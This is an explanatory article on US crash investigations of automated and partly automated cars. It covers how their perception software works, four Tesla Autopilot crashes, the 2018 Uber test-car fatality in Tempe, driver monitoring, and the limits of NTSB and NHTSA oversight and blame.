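# What crash investigations of automated vehicles reveal about perception failures and blame

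## How an automated car perceives the road, and who investigates when it crashes

An automated car uses software to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents, has investigated many crashes of these cars since 2016, when the first fatal one happened in Williston, Florida. The NTSB's overview, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated April 2026), groups these crashes by how much of the driving the car was doing.

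### Who is supposed to be watching

The grouping follows a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 0 and 1, a car may warn of a hazard, brake briefly by itself, or help with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it controls both steering and speed, but the driver must still watch the road, notice what the system misses and take over at any moment. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot work at this level. BlueCruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on some highways, but they are still the driver. Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. A Level 3 system may hand the task back to a person in the driver's seat, while Levels 4 and 5 don't need a person ready to take over.

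Who must watch the road depends on more than the automation level, because companies usually test an unfinished ADS with a paid operator on board. Uber did so with the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system changed lanes, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself, but company rules told the operator to monitor both the road and the software, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The car therefore still depended on a driver, though it was meant to need none. In a robotaxi with an empty front seat, nobody on board has to monitor the road. That duty falls to the software and the company that runs the car, whose remote staff may advise the car without driving it (remote assistance).

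Watching a machine that rarely fails is hard. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes the driver of a partly automated car as a safety monitor. It cites decades of research across several industries and calls humans "poor monitors of automation".

Every system also has an operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, speeds, weather and light for which its makers designed it. Uber limited its Tempe tests to routes it had mapped beforehand, to speeds up to 45 mph, and to weather short of heavy rain or snow, by day or night. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but the operator had to judge the weather. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise works only on certain mapped highways and up to 80 mph, whereas the version that requires hands on the wheel works on any type of road up to 113 mph. The software may enforce a limit in the ODD or leave a person to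 follow it, and the difference matters a good deal after a crash outside the ODD.

### What the sensors measure

Suppose a cyclist riding along the right edge of a road begins to drift left, into the path of an automated car. The car's software must turn raw sensor signals into a decision to brake. Designs differ between companies, but the steps usually come in much the same order, and Uber's 2018 system is a well-documented example.

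An automated car first detects objects with lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return, which gives the distance to each point the light strikes. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and it captures shape well, though rain and fog scatter the pulses. A lidar of the kind on Uber's car needs more than one measurement of an object to work out its speed. Radar does the same with radio waves. It has a long range and measures speed directly, but its echoes carry little information about shape. Cameras supply colour and fine detail, and they are the only one of the three sensors that can capture what a sign says or which traffic light is lit. Their range depends on how large and how visible the object is, so night and glare impair them most. With a single camera, distance has to be inferred.

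Uber's car had eight radars, eleven cameras and one roof-mounted lidar with a range of just over 100 metres. Each radar alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres a second, so the lidar could detect a stationary object about five seconds before the car reached it, and the radar nearly nine. The Ford Mustang Mach-E described in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) has five radars and one forward-facing camera.

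### From detection to braking

The software next combines the signals, a step called sensor fusion. Sensors can disagree. For example, a radar may detect something solid where the camera detects nothing. Uber's software handled this by ranking some sensors above others and newer observations above older ones.

Classification gives the object a label. Uber's system had four: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", meaning unknown. The software used the label to assign the object a goal. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction if the label stayed "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

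Meanwhile the software tracks the object and stores its past positions. It uses this tracking history and the object's assigned goal to predict several possible paths, which it updates with each new position. The history is vital for the drifting cyclist, because one second of positions already shows movement across the car's lane. But Uber's 2018 software dropped the history whenever the label changed. If the cyclist's label went from "bicycle" to "other", the software predicted a stationary object at the side of the road. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

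The motion planner compares an object's predicted path with the car's own. If the paths cross, the planner changes the car's plan, ideally by gently adjusting speed or heading. If they do not cross, the car continues as planned, even if its sensors have clearly detected the object. Detection alone does not make the car stop, so whether it detected the person is often the wrong question to ask after a crash.

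Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, although the car could brake at up to 1 g on a good surface. It also capped how quickly braking could build up, at 5 metres per second cubed. Under these caps, a car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop, including 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking. Uber classed situations that needed harder braking than the caps allowed as emergencies, and relied mainly on the human operator to handle them. A prediction that becomes correct only in the last second or two may therefore come too late for the software to act on.

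### Stationary objects and false alarms

Radar picks out a moving car easily because its speed differs from that of everything around it. A stopped car is harder to distinguish. From a vehicle doing 70 mph, the stopped car, the sign beside it and the overpass beyond it all approach at 70 mph, and a radar with low resolution in height and width can confuse them. Ignoring echoes from stationary objects would keep the vehicle from braking hard for bridges with traffic close behind, but it would also mean occasionally ignoring a stalled car.

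Manufacturers have often accepted a higher risk of missing real obstacles to reduce false alarms. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control (the part of BlueCruise that keeps speed and distance) does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it feared false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and sudden braking without cause. The tradeoff is harder at high speed because the car must pick its target from farther away, where errors are more common. Ford's argument is reasonable as a claim about average risk, but the design means that cruise control may have no planned response to an already stopped vehicle, one of the most dangerous things a car can meet on a fast highway.

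Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant to help in such cases. This separate function brakes when it judges a collision to be imminent, whether a person or an automated system is driving, unless it has been switched off. The same trade-off applies, but the stakes are higher because a needless emergency stop can cause a crash, rather than just annoy the driver as a needless chime does. Ford therefore lets its collision warning act on radar alone for moving objects, but AEB brakes only when radar and camera data together give high confidence. A 2024 US rule will require more of AEB in new cars, with a compliance date of September 2029 for most vehicles. AEB must avoid hitting a moving or stationary vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph, including in darkness.

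AEB is one safety layer, an independent means of preventing a crash, and an attentive driver is another. A driver monitoring system (DMS) is meant to keep the driver attentive. The older kind measures torque, the small turning force of hands on the steering wheel. In the Ford's hands-required mode, the driver gets a warning after 15 seconds without torque. Torque shows that someone is touching the wheel but not where they are looking, and the NTSB considers steering-wheel monitoring inadequate. Ford also uses a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head, and it alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road.

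AEB and partial automation are easy to confuse because one car may have both. In the Associated Press' *NTSB head says systems that let drivers take their hands off* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says automatic braking could improve safety but finds the evidence for partial automation less promising.

### The bodies that investigate

The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often criticises. It must investigate civil aviation accidents, but the U.S. Code lets it choose which highway crashes to investigate, and it chooses few. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives about 1,200 aviation cases a year and about 60 in all other modes of transport combined. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed just two completed cases, Tempe and a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas, and two open ones involving Waymo robotaxis.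 These cases can show how a crash happened, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often such crashes happen.

Once the NTSB takes a case, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets its investigators issue subpoenas, enter property, seize wreckage and decide how and when anyone tests the evidence. They may also invite companies to join as "parties", because the manufacturer often has the only engineers who can decode the data. Lawyers, claimants and insurers may not be parties. A party may propose findings, including a probable cause, but the Board alone decides. Most investigations take one to two years and end with safety recommendations and a probable cause, often with contributing factors ranked below it.

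Those recommendations are not binding, as the trade magazine Progressive Railroading noted in covering a derailment. Many recipients follow them anyway. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports 67 closed as acceptable in 2025, across all modes of transport, and nine closed as unacceptable. The Board has had less success with automated cars. After Tempe, it asked the federal road-safety regulator to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads. In April 2026, the NTSB still marked that request "Open – Unacceptable Response".

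That regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and looks for defects. It focuses more on whether a defect in a whole model or software version poses an unreasonable risk to safety than on any single crash. Evidence may come from owners' complaints, manufacturers, police or the press, and no fixed number of complaints triggers an inquiry. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets a target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for the deeper engineering analysis. If the agency finds a safety defect, the manufacturer may recall the vehicles voluntarily or, as the legal reference site FindLaw notes, NHTSA may order it to. Faulty software counts as a defect just as a faulty part does, and NHTSA requires manufacturers to fix either for free.

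Police and prosecutors ask whether a person or a company committed a crime. Since 2024, federal law has provided for the Board's highway investigations to run concurrently with state investigations, including criminal ones, and for both sides to have timely access to information. The Board has priority over other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General finds signs of an intentional criminal act. Civil courts decide whether someone owes compensation. Companies review their own crashes or hire outside lawyers to do it. A company that has joined an NTSB investigation as a party must give the Board the findings of any internal review, and may be both a source of evidence and a subject of the inquiry.

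### Cause, fault, liability and blame

Under section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Board does not investigate to determine the "rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity." A federal statute, section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to use any part of a Board accident report in a civil action for damages. Congress wanted to keep the Board out of such suits and prevent it from having undue influence on them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011). The ban does not cover the investigators' separate factual reports, which litigants may submit to a court, and the statute's wording does not mention criminal trials.

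Cause, fault, liability and blame are distinct. Suppose the car in the earlier example was a Level 2 car and hit the cyclist while its driver was reading a message. The causes include the driver's inattention, the software's wrong prediction and perhaps a missing bicycle lane. A cause need not involve wrongdoing. Fault means falling short of a standard of conduct, as the driver did by not watching the road. Liability is a legal consequence, such as a duty to pay, and it can exist without fault in the ordinary sense. In much of the United States, for example, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Blame is people's judgment of who deserves reproach, whether or not a court is involved.

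The Board's own wording does not always separate cause from fault. Its probable cause statements for Tempe and the two BlueCruise crashes each cite the "failure" of the person in the driver's seat, and in ordinary English "failure" suggests fault.

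## Accident reports on four Tesla Autopilot crashes, 2016 to 2019

The NTSB investigated four crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2019 in which a Tesla was driving on Autopilot, the company's partial automation. Three of them killed the Tesla's driver. At the time, Autopilot combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver set and slowed for vehicles ahead. Autosteer kept the car in its lane by following the painted lines and any vehicle directly in front. Both relied on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound.

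Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were separate from Autopilot but shared some of its sensors, so a single missed detection could cause all three to fail.

### Trucks crossing the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was travelling at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer and went underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer. His last input, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph.

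The car's records show no sign that its software registered the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Cruise control held its speed, no collision warning sounded, and AEB did not brake. These systems had not malfunctioned. Tesla had designed the warning and AEB for rear-end collisions, in which the vehicle ahead is in the same lane and is slow, stopped or braking, not for a trailer crossing from the side. Cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. Investigators do not know what the camera captured, because the images they recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

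None of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed automatic emergency braking (AEB) to respond to crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. On a test track, a Model S avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. These findings make it hard to call Tesla's AEB unusually poor for its time, but they don't settle whether a car with this limitation should have let its driver use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic.

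Almost the same crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. Shortly before dawn, a truck leaving a farm rolled past a stop sign and crossed a divided highway at about 11 mph, in front of a Model 3 doing 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that the driver switched on Autopilot's cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and its Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. Again neither the driver nor the car braked, and no warning sounded.

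This time investigators had video from the car's forward camera showing the truck crossing the road ahead. Tesla told them that the vision software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar detections had never matched. AEB required a match, so it did not activate. Tesla added that it had not designed its AEB for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed. The weakness seen in the Williston crash remained after nearly three years of new hardware and software.

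In both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, a truck driver failed to yield, and the NTSB attributed the Tesla driver's inattention to overreliance on the automation. The evidence for overreliance is stronger at Williston, where the driver had kept his hands off the wheel for most of 37 minutes on Autopilot. At Delray Beach, investigators had only about ten seconds of driving to judge from, and the driver's wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. The video does support the narrower finding that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to react.

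### A fire engine behind the vehicle ahead

A stationary obstacle is hard enough for a car to detect when it is visible from far away. In Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018, another vehicle hid the obstacle until the last few seconds. A Model S was following a pickup or large SUV in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. Further on, a fire engine stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs what followed from the car's data:

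- From 7 to 4 seconds before the impact, the Tesla travelled at 21 mph while the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank from 148 to 108 feet.
- Between 4 and 3 seconds before the impact, the vehicle ahead moved into the lane on the right.
- Cruise control no longer detected anything ahead and accelerated towards 80 mph, the speed the driver had set.
- At 0.49 seconds, the software detected a stationary object and the collision warning sounded.
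- The Tesla hit the fire engine at 31 mph. AEB never activated.

The fire engine was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

Engineers call this a cut-out. The vehicle ahead hides the obstacle, and when it moves away, cruise control no longer has a slower vehicle to follow. The car then speeds up just when it needs to detect and classify what is in front of it. Tesla told the NTSB that unusual vehicle shapes could delay classification by the automatic emergency braking system. The camera's data were unavailable, so it is hard to tell how much the fire engine's shape mattered compared with the short viewing time. Stationary vehicles were also a problem for other manufacturers. When Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tested such scenarios in 2018, several models performed inadequately.

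Tesla had warned in the owner's manual that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The driver told investigators that he had not read the manual. Even if he had, he might reasonably have expected cruise control to brake more reliably at 21 mph.

### Lane lines that led to a concrete barrier

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot itself steered a Model X towards a concrete barrier. The car was on US Highway 101, in the lane to the right of a left-hand exit. Between the lane and the exit lay a gore, a widening triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, with the barrier at its far end. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autosteer began turning the car left into the gore 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet before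 the impact. Two seconds later, the car was fully inside the gore, and cruise control no longer detected the vehicle it had been following. The car accelerated from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph. It struck the crash attenuator in front of the barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died. No collision warning sounded, and neither the driver nor AEB braked.

Autosteer depended on lane lines. The line between the car's lane and the gore had faded, while the line on the far side of the gore was more prominent. A system that mistook the far line for the edge of its own lane would steer left. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, identified a stronger line on the left of the gore, or both. The NTSB could not determine the exact reason for the error or how the bright sun just left of the camera's view affected the software. It attributed the error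 more generally to the limits of the vision software. Investigators who drove the route four days later, in similar light, could easily see the lines.

AEB did not respond because Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed it mainly to recognise certain vehicle shapes. NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicle targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

The attenuator was a cushion built to crumple and slow a car gradually, but a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not yet replaced it. The Prius hit it at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived too if the state had repaired the attenuator in time.

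This driver had reason to distrust Autopilot at that spot. The car's data show Autosteer pulling left in what appears to be the same area on 27 February and again on 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. He texted a friend about the second incident. On the day of the crash, a game was open in the foreground on his phone, although the logs cannot show whether he was holding it. He knew of a specific failure and did not guard against it, so overreliance does not always come from ignorance of what a system cannot do.

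### Steering torque as a stand-in for attention

In all four cars, Tesla used torque on the steering wheel as its measure of whether the driver was paying attention. The cars recorded the following:

| Crash | Time on Autopilot | Hands detected on the wheel | Hands-off warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 37 minutes | 25 seconds in total | 7 visual, 6 of them followed by a chime |
| Culver City, 2018 | 29 minutes | 78 seconds in total | 4 visual and 1 audible in the last 14 minutes |
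| Mountain View, 2018 | More than 21 minutes | About 66% of the time | 2 visual and 1 audible in the last 19 minutes |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Last 9.9 seconds | Not in the last 7.7 seconds | None |

In the Williston car, a driver could restart the sequence of warnings repeatedly by touching the wheel briefly after each chime and then letting go. That would fit the record of many warnings and very little torque on the wheel. The longest period in which the car detected no hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

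Steering wheel torque doesn't show where a driver is looking, and it can miss a hand that is touching the wheel only lightly. The Culver City driver said he had kept a hand on the wheel, resting it on his knee, while he had coffee and a bagel. The car detected no torque in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device, which would have mattered far more than where his hand was.

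The Mountain View crash is the strongest evidence against using steering-wheel torque to measure driver engagement. Judged by torque alone, its driver was by far the most engaged of the three who had used Autopilot for a long stretch, and the car gave him no hands-off warning in the final 15 minutes. The NTSB had already called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement after the Williston crash. Better measures existed, such as the small infrared camera on the steering column of Cadillac's 2018 CT6, which tracked the driver's head.

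The warnings also came late. Above 45 mph, the Williston car could take one to five minutes to give the first one. In slow traffic on a divided highway, the Culver City car could take ten minutes. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla had made the delay shorter at higher speeds. The first warning came after 60 seconds at 25 mph, about 25 seconds at 69 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe were designed to comply, so a shorter delay was feasible.

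A 15-second limit on hands-off driving would have prompted the drivers at Williston and Culver City well before the impact. It would have made no difference at Mountain View or Delray Beach, where the final hands-off period lasted about six and eight seconds, respectively. Drivers can also satisfy such a prompt by putting a hand on the wheel without looking up.

Stricter monitoring raises the question of what the car should do when a driver ignores its warnings. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Christopher Hart, then a member of the Board, objected to this in a statement attached to the Williston report. He feared that a car stopped on a fast road could set off a chain of collisions, and was unsure whether stopping was better or worse than letting the car continue with an unresponsive driver.

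### What Tesla told drivers and what the software allowed

Tesla warned its customers. Before using Autosteer, drivers had to accept an on-screen notice that the feature was still in beta (unfinished) and was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. They also saw a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched on Autopilot. The 2017 Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations.

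The software enforced few of these conditions. Autopilot worked on any road where it could detect lane markings. Earlier on his last trip, the Williston driver had used it on an undivided two-lane road, where the software capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit. It classed the highway where he crashed as "preferred" and would have let him drive at up to 90 mph. The software could therefore distinguish between types of road, but Tesla used this to cap speeds rather than to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Autopilot also engaged at Delray Beach, where 34 side roads and private driveways met the highway within five miles.

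Hart doubted that written warnings could prevent misuse. Tesla's manual for the Williston car reserved Autosteer for "highways and limited-access roads", and he pointed out that the road where it crashed was arguably a highway. He also thought that few owners read manuals and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to think they didn't need to pay attention. The Culver City driver had not read the manual, as Hart's account would suggest, but he was inattentive even though he understood the system's general limitation. He told investigators that the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself.

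Tesla argued that limits on where a system may operate do not apply at Level 2, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." The NTSB quotes the company as saying that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control. This argument has some merit. The SAE definition of Level 2 leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, and the Mountain View driver's two earlier corrections show that an attentive person could catch a serious steering error within two seconds.

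But the argument assumes an attentive driver, which was missing in all four crashes. Tesla had written the limits itself and knew that its cars could not reliably detect crossing trucks. By allowing Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, it relied on drivers to monitor the system, which people are known to do poorly, where the technology was also weakest.

Limiting Autopilot by type of road would have kept it off in only two of the four crashes, those at Williston and Delray Beach. Even those crashes might still have happened, since the truck drivers would still have pulled out. The limit would have made no difference at Culver City or Mountain View, because both crashes happened on freeways, where Tesla intended Autopilot to be used, although a separate warning covered the faded lines at Mountain View.

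### What became of the recommendations

In September 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 systems. The first, H-17-41, was to build in safeguards that would restrict automation to the conditions it was designed for. The second, H-17-42, was to find a better way of sensing whether the driver was engaged, and to alert drivers who were not. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo told the NTSB what they were doing or planned to do. The NTSB rated their responses acceptable but kept the recommendations open.

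Tesla sent no official response, though it gave investigators details of its revised alerts. The NTSB repeated both recommendations to the company in its February 2020 report on the Mountain View crash and changed their status to "Open – Unacceptable Response". By then, a crash much like the one in Williston had happened in Delray Beach, on the same kind of road and with neither safeguard in place.

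In H-17-38, the Board also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers restricted their systems. NHTSA (2018) said in its formal reply to the Williston recommendations in February 2018 that it had "no current plans" to develop such a method and would use its authority if it found a trend of safety defects. The Board considered this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. NHTSA's approach has the advantage of using evidence about many cars rather than a few crashes, but it offers little protection until that evidence has built up.

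In the Mountain View report, the Board made four new recommendations to NHTSA: add cross traffic and roadside hardware to its collision-avoidance tests, evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk, work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then require monitoring that met them. NHTSA (2020) formally replied that June and later opened an investigation of Autopilot that led to a recall. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a response to NHTSA's early plans for regulating automated driving systems, discussed the four crashes again and argued that regulators preoccupied with higher levels of automation could learn from the partly automated cars already on the road.

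Tesla changed Autopilot without formally answering the NTSB, mostly through wireless software updates. In September 2016, it shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning and began locking them out of Autosteer after three warnings. In June 2018, it added an immediate warning if the software detected unusual lane lines while the driver's hands were off the wheel. The NTSB could not tell whether that warning would have prevented the Mountain View crash. Since 2021, Tesla has also monitored drivers with a camera inside the cabin, and its driver assistance now relies on cameras without the radar and ultrasonic sensors that the crashed cars had. The four reports therefore describe technology that Tesla has largely replaced.

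The common standard the NTSB wanted does not exist. In September 2024, the agency closed a related recommendation that two trade associations tell their members about the need to limit where automation operates. It notes that the United States has no performance standards for partial automation or driver monitoring.

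## The accident report on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Unlike the drivers in the four Tesla crashes, who were using a product on sale to the public, the person in the driver's seat worked for Uber, which paid her to supervise software still in development. Uber gave investigators the recorded data and replayed it for them, so the NTSB's final report describes the software's output almost step by step.

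At that point Mill Avenue has two northbound through lanes, and two left-turn lanes begin to form beside the median. The car was in the right lane. Herzberg came from the median on its left, so she had to cross the turn lanes and the left through lane before she reached its path. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on, and signs on the median told pedestrians to use it. A brick design on the median looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced it with rocks. Herzberg's blood tested positive for methamphetamine, which may have affected how she judged the approaching car.

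### The last 5.6 seconds

The radar supplied the first label below and the lidar supplied the rest. Each entry holds until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left through lane and stationary |
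| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every path Uber's software predicted for Herzberg stayed clear of the car's. The software based each prediction on an object's assigned goal and its tracking history, and both failed here.

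The tracking history failed because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. The NTSB doesn't explain this choice. One possible reason is that a changed label may mean the software has confused two objects, in which case the old positions could belong to something else. The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed at the first detection, but when the lidar detected an "other" object 0.4 seconds later, the software had no speed for it. It had no speed again 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label became "bicycle". A tenth of a second later the software had a little new history, but a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves only 15 centimetres in that time. At that speed, Herzberg would have walked about 4.5 metres since the first detection, nearly all of it across the road.

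The software also predicted Herzberg's path incorrectly. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to calculate a direction, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. While it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary and would consider her a possible obstacle only if she was already directly in the car's path.

A steady "pedestrian" label might have let the software predict the crossing even without a crosswalk, but the label never appeared. The NTSB does not fully explain why. In one passage of its report, it attributes the error to the lack of a crosswalk, but other passages show that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only did not assign them the goal of crossing. A person walking beside a bicycle is also an ambiguous shape. Darkness may have made identification harder by weakening the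 cameras, which capture the finest detail. Herzberg becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before the impact.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking to the right, so this plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. At 1.2 seconds the label changed back to "bicycle", her predicted path lay fully in the car's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software registered an emergency only then. The predicted path seems to have come from the usual goal for a bicycle, now applied to the car's own lane, rather than from detecting that she was crossing.

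In the last seconds before the crash, the car slowed mostly for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to the pedestrian.

### The second without braking

Uber limited deceleration under automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. When avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

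But the car did not alert the operator when the one-second suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mistakenly describes an alert at the start. According to the NTSB, the alert sounded at the end, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

After that second, if the car could still avoid the collision by braking within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe, so it did not brake hard when only a person could prevent the collision. In Tempe, the software planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which switched the system off, and the data do not show whether the slowdown had started by then.

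Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern, since a car that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report on the car's software, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car, although the NTSB does not say how many, if any, followed unexpected braking.

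The Board accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable. The rule against reducing the severity of an impact is harder to defend, because by the time it applied, the software had already spent a second checking the hazard and was about to slow the car anyway.

### How much braking could have achieved

An idealised calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time without Uber's limits on braking. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under steady braking, a car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 27 metres. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which would have stopped it in about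 21 metres.

The table below shows the results of different ways of braking at that moment. Only the last row includes a one-second delay before braking.

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | Stops just short |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

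The third row uses the faster build-up of braking that Uber adopted after the crash. The fourth row applies both of Uber's limits and assumes the car was not already braking. If the calculation includes the car's existing slowdown for the turn, the result falls to about 30 mph.

Removing action suppression alone would have made only a modest difference, though it has attracted much of the attention. With the build-up of braking limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, and the car had 1.2. The limit on build-up therefore mattered more than the limit on braking force. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, the car would have carried about a fifth as much energy at 17 mph as it had at 39 mph.

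The software's earlier prediction errors mattered more. Within both limits on non-emergency braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. It was roughly 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane. If the software had predicted a crossing then, the car could have stopped just in time without an emergency manoeuvre.

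All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they are based on brakes that respond instantly. But they also don't account for a slower car arriving later. With immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have reached the crossing point nearly half a second later than it did, and Herzberg would have been further across the lane.

### What the operator was doing and what she could have seen

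The software left the hardest cases to the operator, but a camera inside the car showed that she was often looking away from the road. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same section of Mill Avenue, on the previous lap of the test route.

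In the last three minutes before the impact, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

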